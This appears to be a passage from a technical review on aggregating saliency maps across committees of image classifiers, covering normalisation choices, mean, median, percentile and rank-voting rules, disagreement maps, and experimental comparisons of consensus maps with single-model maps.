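Other work combines one model's maps across many images. *ConsensusXAI* groups the maps of images from one class, such as a retinal disease, and draws a "consensus map" for each class. Hinns and Martens average saliency over named parts, such as a zebra's mane, because the same part appears in different places in different photographs. When several models classify the same photograph, their maps line up, so a user can combine them pixel by pixel.

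### The procedure

Li and colleagues describe combining maps across models as an election in which each model in a committee votes with its map. The procedure has eight steps.

1. Choose the committee.
2. Fix the class to explain.
3. Decide what to do with members that misclassify the image.
4. Compute every member's map with the same attribution method, the same kind of output and the same baseline picture.
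5. Bring the maps to one resolution.
6. Normalise them, so that their scores are on a common scale.
7. Combine them into one map.
8. Report how much the members differ.

The consensus map depends on which models are in the committee. With ten ResNets and two vision transformers, it mostly describes the ResNets. A user who wants both kinds to count equally can average the maps within each architecture first and then average the two results. Dropout can produce a committee from one trained network, which takes less compute than training several. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) leaves dropout on after training, so that each pass through the network uses a different random subset of its units. However, these variants all come from one training run, so they may all lack a strategy that a separately trained network would have learned.

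Every map should be for the same class, usually the correct label or the committee's overall prediction. A member that predicts a different class still has a logit for the chosen class, so it also has a map. That map belongs in the consensus if the aim is to explain the committee's joint output, because the member contributes to that output, but it is better left out if the aim is to find what allows models to recognise the object.

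Leaving members out makes the committee differ from image to image, so the report should give the number of members behind each map. This may affect only a few images. In several datasets that Apicella and colleagues studied, the models gave stable predictions for most examples and disagreed mainly on a small subset.

The fifth step starts by returning each map to its position in the original photograph, because networks may crop and resize the photograph differently before classifying it. The grids may also differ, for example 7 by 7 cells for one network and 14 by 14 for another. Enlarging the coarse map makes the grids match but adds no detail. Reducing the finer map to the coarse grid is safer, because every cell of the result then contains information from every network. For contribution scores, adding up the fine cells inside each coarse cell keeps the total the same.

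Normalisation should come after averaging over larger cells, because the averaging reduces the effect of the few extreme pixels that can make a scaled map almost black.

### Putting the maps on one scale

Suppose three models score four regions of a photograph as follows.

| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Model B | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
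| Model C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The mean of the raw scores is (0.40, 3.53, 13.33, 0.03). Region 3 appears to matter most by far, even though only model A uses it, because model A's scores are much larger than the other models' scores.

Min-max scaling subtracts each map's lowest score and divides by the difference between its highest and lowest scores, so that every map runs from 0 to 1. The three maps become (0, 0.25, 1, 0), (1, 0.5, 0, 0) and (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5), and region 1 now has the highest mean. Li and colleagues use min-max scaling for SmoothGrad maps. Other common scalings divide each map by the sum of its scores, as Rieger and Hansen do, or by its length (the square root of the sum of its squared scores). Z-scoring subtracts the map's mean and divides by its standard deviation.

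| Scaling before averaging | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 3.53 | 13.33 | 0.03 |
| Min-max | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Sum of one | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Length of one | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Z-score | 0.72 | 0.05 | −0.21 | −0.56 |

All four scalings rank region 1 first, but they differ on which region comes second. Scaling each map to a sum of one gives concentrated maps higher peaks than diffuse ones. Model A's map has 80% of its total in region 3, so that region ranks just above region 2 under this scaling.

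Min-max scaling is a poor choice for signed maps because it moves the zero point. It turns the scores (−1, 0, 3) into (0, 0.25, 1), so the region that lowered the logit now looks unused and the unused region looks mildly important. Dividing by the largest absolute value instead keeps zero in place and gives (−0.33, 0, 1).

Some formulas that look like normalisation still depend on the scale of the scores. For LIME maps, Li and colleagues square each score, divide it by the length of the map and then average over the members. If all the scores in a map double, their squares quadruple and the length doubles, so the result still doubles. In the example, this rule gives region 3 a score of 12.9 and region 1 only 0.35. Squaring also discards the sign, so a superpixel that counts against the class adds to the consensus. The rule therefore suits committees whose scores are already similar in size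 and mostly positive.

All the scalings in the table treat each map separately, which gives every model equal weight on every image. This can magnify noise. If model C's scores usually reach 2 but reach only 0.2 on this photograph, it may have found almost nothing there, but scaling still stretches its map to the full range. An alternative is to compute one scale per model from many images. Model C's map would then have a maximum of about 0.1 here and hardly affect the result. *MS-AGG* (2026), which combines scores for identifying molecules, makes the same distinction between z-scores computed within each query and z-scores that use one mean and standard deviation for the whole dataset.

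### Mean, median, minimum and percentiles

The table applies several rules to the min-max scaled maps. The standard deviation in the last row is the disagreement map.

| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, scaled | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Model B, scaled | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Model C, scaled | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Median | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
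| Minimum | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Region 1 has the highest mean and median, although model A gives it no score. Region 2 is the only region that all three models use. The minimum shows this directly, and the disagreement map shows it with a low value of 0.12.

The mean gives some weight to every feature that any model uses, so it can be more spread out than any of the individual maps. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, give the example of the maps (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Each puts all its weight on one feature, but their mean, (−0.5, 0.5), spreads the weight evenly over both.

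The median removes any region that only a minority of members use, such as region 3. This protects the consensus from one faulty map, but it also hides a strategy that two members out of five share. Bhatt and colleagues note that the mean minimizes the total squared distance to the members' maps, while the median minimizes the total absolute distance. A single extreme score therefore affects the mean much more than the median.

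The minimum keeps a region only if every member's map shows it, so one bad map can erase it. Suppose all the members use a region, but each map has an independent 10% chance of missing it. The minimum still shows the region in 73% of cases with three members, but in only 12% with 20. Large committees therefore need a less strict rule, such as a low percentile. *How Much Can I Trust You?* explains that a pixel with a positive 5th percentile has a positive score in 95% of the maps.

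*Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) draws maps at several percentiles for a classifier of faults in electrical power signals. A score that is high even at a low percentile means that nearly all the sampled models gave a high score, while one that is high only at a high percentile means that only a few did. The paper defines the 5th percentile of S maps as the score at position 0.05 × S, rounded up, when the scores are sorted in ascending order. With 20 maps or fewer, this is the lowest score.

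At the other extreme, the maximum shows everything that at least one member uses. In the example it is (1, 0.5, 1, 0.5), which hardly separates the regions. In *Explainability of CNN Based Classification Models for Acoustic Signal*, Faruqui, McIntire and colleagues (2025) used the maximum as one of two ways to merge Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT maps of a birdsong classifier. *ConsensusXAI* reports that combining maps across images with a maximum produced no meaningful consensus maps.

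Some rules reduce the score of regions on which the members disagree. One subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. In the example, subtracting half the standard deviation leaves region 1 ahead of region 2, at 0.43 to 0.36, but subtracting all of it puts region 2 ahead, at 0.30 to 0.20. The ranking therefore depends on the multiple, which cannot be determined from the maps.

Rieger and Hansen instead divide the mean by the standard deviation plus a constant. The constant prevents division by numbers close to zero, and they set it to ten times the average standard deviation in their dataset. With a constant that large, the divisor varies little from one region to another. In the example it would range only from about 3.4 to 3.7, and region 1 would still rank first. This probably explains why their rule and the ordinary mean scored within half a point of each other on all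 five networks they tested.

### What the averaged map explains

The mean of several gradient maps is also the gradient map of a single function, the average of the members' logits. If S_i is member i's logit for the chosen class and m is the number of members, then

∂/∂x [(1/m) Σ_i S_i(x)] = (1/m) Σ_i ∂S_i(x)/∂x

because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. If one member's logit rises by 3 per unit of brightness at some pixel and another's falls by 1, their average rises by 1.

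Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) prove in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* that, for any attribution method that is linear in the model's output, the average of the models' maps equals the map of their averaged output. The result covers the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients with a common baseline, and one form of LRP in ReLU networks, except at the isolated points where a ReLU has no gradient. The user can therefore save memory by explaining the models one at a time and averaging the maps, instead of loading all the networks at once.

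Taking absolute values before averaging breaks the equality. Suppose two members have gradients of 1 and −1 at a pixel. The gradient of the averaged logit is 0 there, but the mean of the absolute values is 1. Applying a ReLU before averaging has a similar effect. Scores of 3 and −2 average to 0.5, but after a ReLU they become 3 and 0, which average to 1.5. Standard Grad-CAM applies its ReLU to each map, so a mean of Grad-CAM maps overstates regions where the members' scores differ in sign.

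Averaging the maps before taking absolute values and averaging them afterward are both valid. Averaging first shows how the committee's joint logit responds, while taking absolute values first shows how strongly its members respond on average. A user who wants to know which regions models can use may prefer to take absolute values first, because a region that pushes two models' logits in opposite directions still affects both. The two maps can look quite different, so a report should state which order it used.

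Normalising the maps also breaks the equality. If the user divides member i's gradient map by its largest absolute value d_i, the mean becomes the gradient of (1/m) Σ_i S_i/d_i, with each d_i held fixed. This is a different committee, in which models with small gradients get more weight. The raw mean in the four-region example may therefore be the right map for some purposes. If the scores are true contributions to the logits, the averaged logit does depend mostly on region 3, but it would be wrong to conclude that most of the models use that region.

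Many committees average probabilities instead of logits when they classify an image. The gradient of the averaged probability is still the average of the members' gradients, but confident members count for less because their gradients nearly vanish. With two classes, the gradient of a member's probability P for the chosen class is the gradient of its logit difference multiplied by P × (1 − P). This factor is 0.24 when P is 0.6 and 0.0001 when P is 0.9999, which is 2,400 times smaller. If the gradients of two such members' logit differences are similar in size, the combined map reflects almost only the uncertain member, even though the confident one contributed more to the prediction.

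Integrated Gradients avoids much of this problem because its scores add up to the total rise in probability from the baseline. For a plain gradient, averaging logits works better. Centring each model's logits first, as described earlier, keeps their arbitrary shared terms out of the average.

### Why averaging reduces error, and when it does not

The usual argument for averaging is that it cancels the members' errors. Suppose a true map T exists, and let L_i be member i's map and L̄ the mean map. The difference between a member's map and the truth has two parts:

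L_i − T = (L_i − L̄) + (L̄ − T)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the members gives a square for each part and a cross term. The cross term is zero, because the differences L_i − L̄ add up to zero. This leaves

(1/m) Σ_i ‖L_i − T‖² = ‖L̄ − T‖² + (1/m) Σ_i ‖L_i − L̄‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The squared error of the mean map therefore equals the members' average squared error minus their spread. Rieger and Hansen derive this for several methods on one model, but the algebra is the same for several models.

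For the scaled maps in the four-region example, the spread is 0.51. Suppose model B's map, (1, 0.5, 0, 0), is the true one. The squared errors of the three maps are then 2.06, 0 and 0.25, which average 0.77. The mean map's error is 0.77 − 0.51 = 0.26, which is much lower than the average error but higher than model B's and slightly higher than model C's.

Bhatt and colleagues prove a related bound, that the mean map is at most as far from the best possible explanation as its members are on average. They conclude that aggregating does better than using one explanation alone, but the bound shows only that it does no worse than the average member. That guarantee is still useful when nobody knows which member is best. If one member is known to be much more faithful than the rest, averaging it with them can easily make the result worse. An error that all the members share does not add to their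 spread, so averaging leaves it unchanged.

The identity holds for any T, even a blank map or an unrelated drawing, so it cannot show that a true map exists. A committee of different models may not have a single true map. For example, the two cat classifiers described earlier, one using only the ears and the other only the snout, would each have a different one.

If every member's map is perfectly faithful to its own model, the members' errors are all zero. The mean map, used to describe the individual members, has an average squared error equal to the spread, or 0.51 in the example. Averaging therefore increases the error by the spread in this case, whereas it reduces the error by the spread when all the models share one true map.

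Real committees probably lie in between. If each map is its model's true map plus independent noise, averaging m maps divides the variance of the noise by m. The result estimates the average of the members' true maps, which shows how much the committee relies on each region on average but need not describe any of the models. The earlier noise checks can indicate how much of the spread is noise.

Apicella and colleagues found that a stricter accuracy limit barely changed the agreement between maps. This is also evidence against a single true map, because if there were one, the maps of more accurate models should come closer to it.

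When the models fall into distinct groups, one map per group is more informative than a single average. Bykov and colleagues computed gradient maps for a Fashion-MNIST picture of trousers, using many dropout variants of one small network. A clustering algorithm sorted the maps into seven groups. They drew the mean map of each group and treated the group's share of the maps as the strength of the strategy that group represented. In the four-region example, models B and C would form one group and model A the other.

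### Voting by rank

Rank voting avoids having to choose a scale by using only the order of the regions in each map. In a Borda count, a region gets one point for every region ranked below it, and tied regions share their points equally. Model A ranks region 3 first and region 2 second, with regions 1 and 4 tied for last, so regions 1 to 4 get 0.5, 2, 3 and 0.5 points. Model B gives them 3, 2, 0.5 and 0.5, and model C gives them 3, 1.5, 0 and 1.5. The totals are 6.5, 5.5, 3.5 and 2.5, so region 1 again ranks first.

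Ties between pixels need care because a ReLU may leave a map at zero over much of the image. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which uses voting rules to compare language models, gives tied candidates their average rank. Breaking ties by position instead would favour one corner of the image.

Three other rules use the rankings differently.

- Reciprocal rank fusion gives a region 1/(k + r) points for rank r, usually with k = 60 as in *MS-AGG*. With four regions, the points barely differ between ranks and the order is the same as Borda's. With 256 patches, first place is worth about five times as much as last place, and most of the difference comes from the higher ranks.
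- Kemeny-Young looks for the ranking that disagrees with the members' rankings on the fewest pairs of regions. Four regions have only 24 possible orders, but ten have 3.6 million, so checking every order is impractical for a detailed map.
- Schulze's method counts how many members prefer each region in every pair. If these majorities form a circle, with region 1 beating 2, 2 beating 3 and 3 beating 1, it compares chains of victories and judges each chain by its weakest one.

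In the example, Kemeny-Young and Schulze put region 1 first and region 2 second, because two of the three models rank region 1 above every other region. Neither rule accounts for the fact that model A does not use region 1 at all. Rank voting also discards the size of the differences between scores. In a pixel map, the order of thousands of almost irrelevant pixels affects the Borda totals, even though that order may be only noise. Ranking larger patches reduces this problem. Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, average the absolute scores within patches of 14 by 14 pixels before voting.

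These rules have theoretical support only under certain assumptions. Xu and colleagues describe a model in which one true ranking π* exists and each map's ranking π is a noisy copy of it:

P(π | π*) ∝ exp(−γ × d(π, π*))

Here d is a distance between rankings and γ controls the noise. A ranking becomes less likely the further it is from the true one. If d counts the pairs that two rankings order differently and γ is 1, each additional pair in the wrong order makes a ranking about 2.7 times less likely.

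If the rankings are also independent, their joint probability is the product of their individual probabilities, which is proportional to exp(−γ × Σ_i d(π_i, π*)). This probability is highest for the π* with the smallest total distance to the members' rankings. When d counts the pairs that two rankings order differently, that π* is the Kemeny-Young ranking, which is therefore the maximum-likelihood estimate of the true ranking under this model.

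Xu and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on the same data are not independent, but they consider the shape of the noise more important. To check this shape, they measure each map's distance to the combined ranking, which stands in for the unknown true one, and test whether the distances follow the expected exponential distribution. In their experiments with ten attribution methods on one network, voting without this check did not always beat the best single map. The check can miss an error that the maps share, because the combined ranking contains the same error and the maps all lie close to it.

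The assumption that all the rankings are noisy versions of one true ranking also fails when the models follow two different strategies. Suppose half the committee ranks the parts of an animal as head, body, tail, legs, and the other half as legs, body, tail, head. One model from each half together give the head 3 points, the body 4, the tail 2 and the legs 3. The body wins the Borda count, although no model ranks it first. Noise alone would not produce this split, so the user should report the two groups separately.

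### Disagreement maps

A disagreement map shows the spread of the members' scores at each pixel, usually as a standard deviation. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that drew a mean map and a variance map for a set of Bayesian networks, whose weights follow a probability distribution instead of being fixed. Variance was low for features that were consistently important and high for those whose importance changed from network to network.

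Disagreement is zero where every member gives a score of zero, so low disagreement alone does not show that a region is important. The user has to read it together with the mean map. A simpler addition is to count the members that score each region above some threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, the counts in the example are 2, 3, 1 and 1, so only region 2 scores above the threshold in all three models.

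As a committee grows, the uncertainty of the mean shrinks. For independent members, it is roughly the standard deviation divided by the square root of their number. The standard deviation itself does not shrink steadily, so a large committee can have a precise consensus map even when its members' maps differ widely.

Disagreement can also be measured for each model. Li and colleagues calculate the similarity between a model's map and the consensus map for each image, then average over all images to get the model's consensus score. They use cosine similarity for LIME maps. For the scaled maps in the example, the cosine similarities to the mean are 0.49 for model A and 0.90 for models B and C. These values overstate agreement because the mean includes each model's own map. Compared with the mean of the other two models, model A scores 0.11, model B 0.73 and model C 0.70. In a committee of 80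 models, the difference would be small.

Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, connect disagreement between maps to disagreement between predictions. Suppose each member's scores R_1, R_2 and so on add up to its output y. The variance of the outputs across the committee is then

Var(y) = Σ_i Σ_j Cov(R_i, R_j)

The terms with i = j are the variances of the individual regions, which form the disagreement map in squared units. Each of the other terms measures whether the scores in two regions rise and fall together across models.

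These other terms can cancel the disagreement map completely. Suppose one model gives the ears 3 points and the snout 0, and another gives the ears 0 and the snout 3. Both logits are 3, so the variance of the outputs is 0. Each region has a variance of 2.25, and the covariance between them is −2.25, which enters the sum twice, so the total is 2.25 + 2.25 − 4.5 = 0. The models produce the same output from different regions, so a bright disagreement map is not a sign that the prediction is uncertain. The calculation requires unnormalised scores, because min-max scaled maps no longer add up to the outputs.

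Bley and colleagues tested whether disagreement maps can reveal gaps in the training data. They trained five VGG-16 networks to classify celebrity photographs as male or female, after removing the images with eyeglasses from the training data. On test images with eyeglasses, the disagreement was concentrated on the glasses, and it fell there after further training on the removed images. The same happened with hats. They used the 100 test images on which the extra training reduced uncertainty most, so the effect is probably smaller on average.

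In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) examined such maps, which they call uncertainty attributions. They point out that the variance of the maps explains the prediction's uncertainty only if the attribution method is linear in the output and its scores sum to that output. LIME and sampled versions of SHAP do not qualify, because their own random sampling adds to the variance.

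On a dataset of wine measurements, they computed the uncertainty attributions repeatedly with different random seeds, using dropout variants of one network. The rank correlation between runs was 0.97 for Integrated Gradients but only 0.13 for LIME and 0.005 for SHAP. Cosine similarity did not reveal how much the LIME and SHAP rankings changed, because it was above 0.94 for all three methods. Variances are never negative, so two sets of them point in broadly similar directions.

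Schiller and colleagues also changed parts of the input and checked whether those parts moved up in the uncertainty ranking. The changed parts did move up for Integrated Gradients on the wine data. On MNIST, the researchers inverted the colours of 25 random patches in each image, and the changed patches moved down on average for all four attribution methods. All the variants came from one trained network and may have responded to the strange patches in the same way. Models can therefore show low disagreement in a region that none of them has learned to interpret.

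## How consensus maps compare with single-model maps in experiments

Researchers have mostly tested consensus maps by measuring how well they overlap an object in the photograph. In the largest such experiment, Li and colleagues found that the consensus map overlapped birds better than the map from any single model in the group. Other studies average the maps from a few networks, or combine several attribution methods on one network, with mixed results. A combined map usually scores higher than the average of the individual maps, but it less often outscores the best of them.

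### A committee of more than 80 networks

Li and colleagues started from about 100 publicly available networks trained on ImageNet. They left out the very large ones and kept those that take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so that LIME could use the same superpixels for every network. This left a committee of 81. For a second committee, they used the same training settings to adapt 85 ImageNet networks to CUB-200, the collection of bird photographs, which includes an outline of each bird.

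They made one consensus map with LIME and one with SmoothGrad. If L_jk is model j's score for superpixel k, m is the number of models and ‖L_j‖ is the length of model j's map, the LIME consensus is

c_k = (1/m) × Σ_j L_jk² / ‖L_j‖

For SmoothGrad, it is the mean of the min-max scaled maps.

The LIME consensus scores are cosine similarities. Because the consensus contains squared scores, even a committee of identical models would score slightly below 1. For example, three superpixels with scores of 4, 1 and 1 give a cosine of 0.97.

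For SmoothGrad, the similarity between two maps a and b is

exp(−½ × (‖a − b‖/σ)²)

where σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. These scores are hard to read as amounts. On ImageNet, DenseNet161 scored 0.038 and AlexNet 0.021. For a single image, those values would mean distances of 2.55σ and 2.77σ, so a score almost twice as high belongs to a map only 8% closer to the consensus. The order of the models is more informative than the size of the gaps.

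### Overlap with birds and accuracy

On the bird photographs, Li and colleagues used average precision to measure overlap. The consensus map scored higher than the maps from each of the 85 networks, with both LIME and SmoothGrad. Among the single-network LIME maps, average precision ranged from 0.343 for AlexNet to 0.643 for DPN131.

They also calculated how several quantities vary together across the models.

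| Quantities correlated across models | LIME | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus score and accuracy, ImageNet | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Consensus score and accuracy, birds | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Overlap with the bird and accuracy | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Overlap with the bird and consensus score | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Smaller committees of about 20 networks gave similar results on photographs of cars, flowers and food, where the LIME consensus scores correlated with accuracy at 0.95, 0.88 and 0.91.

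These correlations depend heavily on the weakest networks. AlexNet classified 57.5% of ImageNet images correctly and had a LIME consensus score of 0.594, far below most of the committee. Among the stronger networks, the pattern is much less clear. DenseNet121 was 75.5% accurate and scored 0.859, while SENet154_vd was 80.3% accurate but scored only 0.807. Within the 16 ResNets, the positive correlation disappeared. The consensus score can therefore help identify a poor network without labelled test images, but it is a bad way to choose between two good ones.

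*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that larger networks do not consistently produce better-placed maps. The high correlation between accuracy and overlap might suggest otherwise, since larger networks are usually more accurate.

### Why the consensus might overlap better

Overlap with the bird measures localisation, not faithfulness. Li and colleagues assume that the object's pixels are the ones that separate the classes. This is a reasonable guess for photographs with one main object but would be wrong for a network that recognises a seabird partly by the water. To test faithfulness, a researcher could cover the region ranked highest in the consensus map and record how far each member's logit falls, then repeat the test with an equal area ranked highest in that member's own map. The two falls should be similar if the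 consensus describes what the members use.

Part of the improvement may also come from averaging out noise in the attribution method. LIME's maps vary from run to run even on one network. The bird consensus averages 85 LIME maps, which cancels out much of this randomness, but each network's own map doesn't get this benefit. A fairer comparison would average 85 LIME runs on each network before measuring its overlap. If the consensus still had higher overlap, the improvement would have to come from differences between the networks.

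At least some of the benefit of averaging saliency maps does not come from agreement between separately trained models. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, added random noise to a single network's weights and averaged the maps of the noisy copies. This did significantly better than the baseline methods on several evaluation criteria.

Including a model's own map in the consensus overstates the model's agreement with it. If every pair of m equal-length maps has a cosine similarity of zero, each map still has a similarity of 1/√m to their plain average. That is 0.11 for 81 models, which hardly matters, but 0.45 for five. Leaving the model's own map out of the average removes this effect, although the committee may still include closely related models.

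*AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), a paper on explaining sound-based classifiers for poultry disease, argues that similarity to a consensus does not show whether models agree more than they would by chance. For LIME, one way to estimate the chance level is to shuffle each map's scores among the superpixels and recalculate the consensus. Most of the models' similarity scores should be well above those of the shuffled maps.

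The choice of images and models also limits the result. ImageNet and the bird collection mostly show one main object, and in an example photograph with several objects, the consensus only partly matched the objects' outlines. The committees contained well-known networks that perform well, but no vision transformers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this selection could bias their analysis, and add that a committee with many randomly guessing networks would give a nearly uniform map.

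### An explanation of the data

Li and colleagues set out to find the features that many models share, and they regard the consensus as an explanation of the data instead of any individual model. They express this as

p(f) = ∫ p(f | M) p(M) dM

Here p(f | M) is the importance of feature f according to model M, and p(M) is the weight of that model. Averaging over all possible models removes the dependence on any one of them. In practice, the average over the committee replaces the integral.

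A single-model map shows what one model uses, while a consensus map shows what models can use, but the consensus map still depends on p(M), and therefore on which models are in the committee. A high consensus value shows that many of the committee's models use a region, which is not quite the same as the region being informative. Suppose 60 of 80 cat classifiers use only the ears, 20 use only the snout, and all 80 are always right. The ears then score three times as high as the snout, although either part is enough to identify a cat.

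### How many models are enough, and what they cost

To find out how large a committee needs to be, Li and colleagues drew 20 random committees of each size from the 85 bird classifiers. Consensus maps from about 15 networks overlapped the birds almost as well as the map from all 85. They suggest using 15 and say that five may also work.

Changing the committee did not greatly affect the consensus scores either. Each of 20 trials combined the 16 ResNets with 10 to 20 other networks chosen at random. The ResNets' scores from these committees had an average correlation of 0.96 with their scores from the full committee. But all the committees came from the same pool, and in the bird experiment every network was pretrained on ImageNet. Fifteen networks are enough to reproduce that pool's consensus, but a pool of transformers might have a different one.

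On a single V100 graphics processor, adapting one network to the bird photographs took about an hour. LIME took about 15 seconds per image for each network, and SmoothGrad took about 3 seconds.

| Committee | LIME, one image | SmoothGrad, one image | LIME, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 networks | 75 seconds | 15 seconds | 21 hours |
| 15 networks | 3.75 minutes | 45 seconds | 63 hours |
| 85 networks | 21 minutes | 4.25 minutes | 354 hours |

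For a single diagnosis or a few suspicious photographs, 15 networks are affordable if they already exist. Training them is usually the larger expense.

### Consensus scores and human judgement

Li and colleagues also compared the consensus scores of five networks with two measures of their interpretability. The first, Network Dissection, counts the units in a network whose feature maps overlap visual concepts that people have outlined, such as materials or parts of objects. The second was a study with about thirty participants. Each participant saw maps from two unnamed networks for the same image and chose the map that better revealed its network's reasoning. The preferred network received three points, and in a tie each network received one.

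| | DenseNet161 | ResNet152 | VGG16 | GoogLeNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection, rank | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| User study, average points | 1.715 | 1.625 | 1.585 | 1.170 | 0.840 |
| Consensus score, LIME | 0.849 | 0.846 | 0.821 | 0.734 | 0.594 |
| Consensus score, SmoothGrad | 0.038 | 0.037 | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.021 |

The rankings are identical except for the first two networks in Network Dissection, whose consensus scores are almost equal. But the comparison covers only five networks, and they differ in more than interpretability. AlexNet is much less accurate than the two leading networks, so accuracy could explain part of the match. The participants could not know how a network had reached its answer. They could judge only whether a map looked like a sensible explanation, and a map that covers the object usually does. The 2021 paper calls the correlation "coincidental".

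### Networks with different starting weights

A committee can consist of networks with the same architecture. In *Improving Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2022), Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues averaged the maps of up to 11 networks that had the same base but different random starting weights in their final classification layers. In one task, VGG16 and ResNet networks learned to classify birds' bills as small, medium or large. Each map's centre of mass is the average position of its pixels, weighted by their scores. The researchers measured the distance from this centre to a point that people had marked on the bill. Averaging the maps shortened this distance for five attribution methods on both architectures.

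The result is less impressive than it looks, because the experiment compared the averaged map with the average performance of its members. Suppose one map is centred 10 pixels to the left of the bill and another 10 pixels to the right. Their average distance from the bill is 10 pixels, but if the scores in each map add up to the same total, the averaged map is centred on the bill. With equal totals, the centre of the averaged map is always the average of the members' centres, so its distance from any point, even one on a tree in the background, can't exceed the members' average distance. The averaged map was therefore almost certain to do better than its members' average, whatever the networks had learned.

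A similar argument applies to their second bird task, in which networks classified wing patterns and the researchers correlated the maps with the outlines of wings in 594 photographs. If the members' maps have equal standard deviations and their correlations with the outlines are positive on average, the averaged map's correlation is at least as high as that average.

Their results for skin lesions are stronger evidence, since intersection over union has no such guarantee. Five networks learned to detect features such as streaks and small cysts in 2,594 images on which dermatologists had outlined them. The averaged maps overlapped the outlines better than the individual networks' maps did on average. The gain was clear for Grad-CAM and LIME, and small but statistically significant for the two pixel-level methods, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient. For every method except Grad-CAM,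 the averaged maps covered more of the outlined area and highlighted less outside it. The averaged Grad-CAM maps covered more both inside and outside the outlines, but the increase inside was larger.

Pazzani and colleagues also tried two ways of giving each network different training data. In the first, each of ten networks learned from nine tenths of the images. In the second, each learned from a random sample drawn with replacement, so some images appeared several times and others not at all. For bill length, the averaged maps in both cases came closer to the marked points than the maps of a single network trained on all the data. That network was not a member of the committee, so the averaged maps could have done worse. Here too, the researchers did not compare the averaged maps with those of the best committee member.

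In a study with 26 experienced birdwatchers, each participant saw 24 photographs twice, once with a LIME map from one VGG16 and once with the average of the maps from 11 VGG16s. The birds belonged to five pairs of similar species, including the common goldeneye and Barrow's goldeneye, which differ in the shape of a cheek patch and the pattern on the wings. In the example photograph, the averaged map highlighted both features. On a scale from 1 to 7, the median rating for whether the map emphasised the important areas was 4 for the single map and 5.5 for the average, and the median for whether participants would recommend it was 3 and 5 respectively. Participants' accuracy hardly changed, at 90.1% with the single map and 91.3% with the average, but it was already high, which left little room for improvement.

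Other experiments in the same paper suggest that better heatmaps may not help people much. When 21 expert birdwatchers compared five kinds of annotation, they rated heatmaps lowest and labelled arrows highest. In a study of 336 students learning to tell similar birds apart, labelled arrows sped up learning compared with no annotation, but heatmaps did not. These heatmaps were not consensus maps, but averaging maps across models would not add labels.

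### Other tests across models

In the chest X-ray study described earlier, the pooled maps overlapped the radiologists' outlines better than even the best single checkpoint's maps did.

Some newer work averages across models without comparing map quality in this way. For example, Re Depaolini and Hasson mapped the combined prediction of their 60 models but did not score these maps against single-model maps. The models' better joint predictions do not guarantee better maps, because an ensemble can correct its members' errors and still rely on regions that have little to do with human judgement.

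*The Attribution Impossibility* studies feature rankings rather than image maps, but its results bear on how to choose a committee. It finds that averaging scores across copies of the same model trained with different random seeds is enough to make the ranking stable. Deliberately making the models more diverse spreads credit slightly more evenly among correlated features. For images, a more varied committee may still be worth the effort if the aim is to find features that a single architecture would miss.

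### Combining several methods on one network

Studies that combine several attribution methods describe only one network. They are still useful here because they compare combinations with the best single map and measure the effect on the network's output rather than the overlap with an object.

*Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* averaged the maps of seven methods for a ResNet-18. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the average had an insertion score of 0.381, better than any of the seven. Its deletion score of 0.030 was close to the best, and the three methods that did better on deletion did much worse on insertion. One reason may be that averaging spreads a map over a larger area, which tends to help on insertion and hurt on deletion.

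In the same study, subtracting half the standard deviation from the mean raised the insertion score to 0.390 and left the deletion score almost unchanged. The same rule slightly improved both scores on a traffic-sign dataset. More elaborate rules mostly did no better than the plain average, so a user who wants to penalise disagreement has little reason to choose anything more complicated than this subtraction.

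Xu and colleagues got less encouraging results for the plain average. They combined ten methods and covered the 20 highest-ranked patches with the dataset's mean colour. Each patch was 14 by 14 pixels, so together they covered 8% of a 224 by 224 pixel image. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on a collection of skin images. "Performance" is how well the network classified the covered images, and lower values are better in every column.

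| Map | ImageNet, performance | ImageNet, predictions | Skin, performance | Skin, predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Plain average | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Four voting rules, unfiltered | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.42 to 0.47 | 0.51 to 0.55 | 0.58 to 0.66 |
| Four voting rules, filtered | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.37 to 0.43 | 0.48 to 0.49 | 0.54 to 0.57 |

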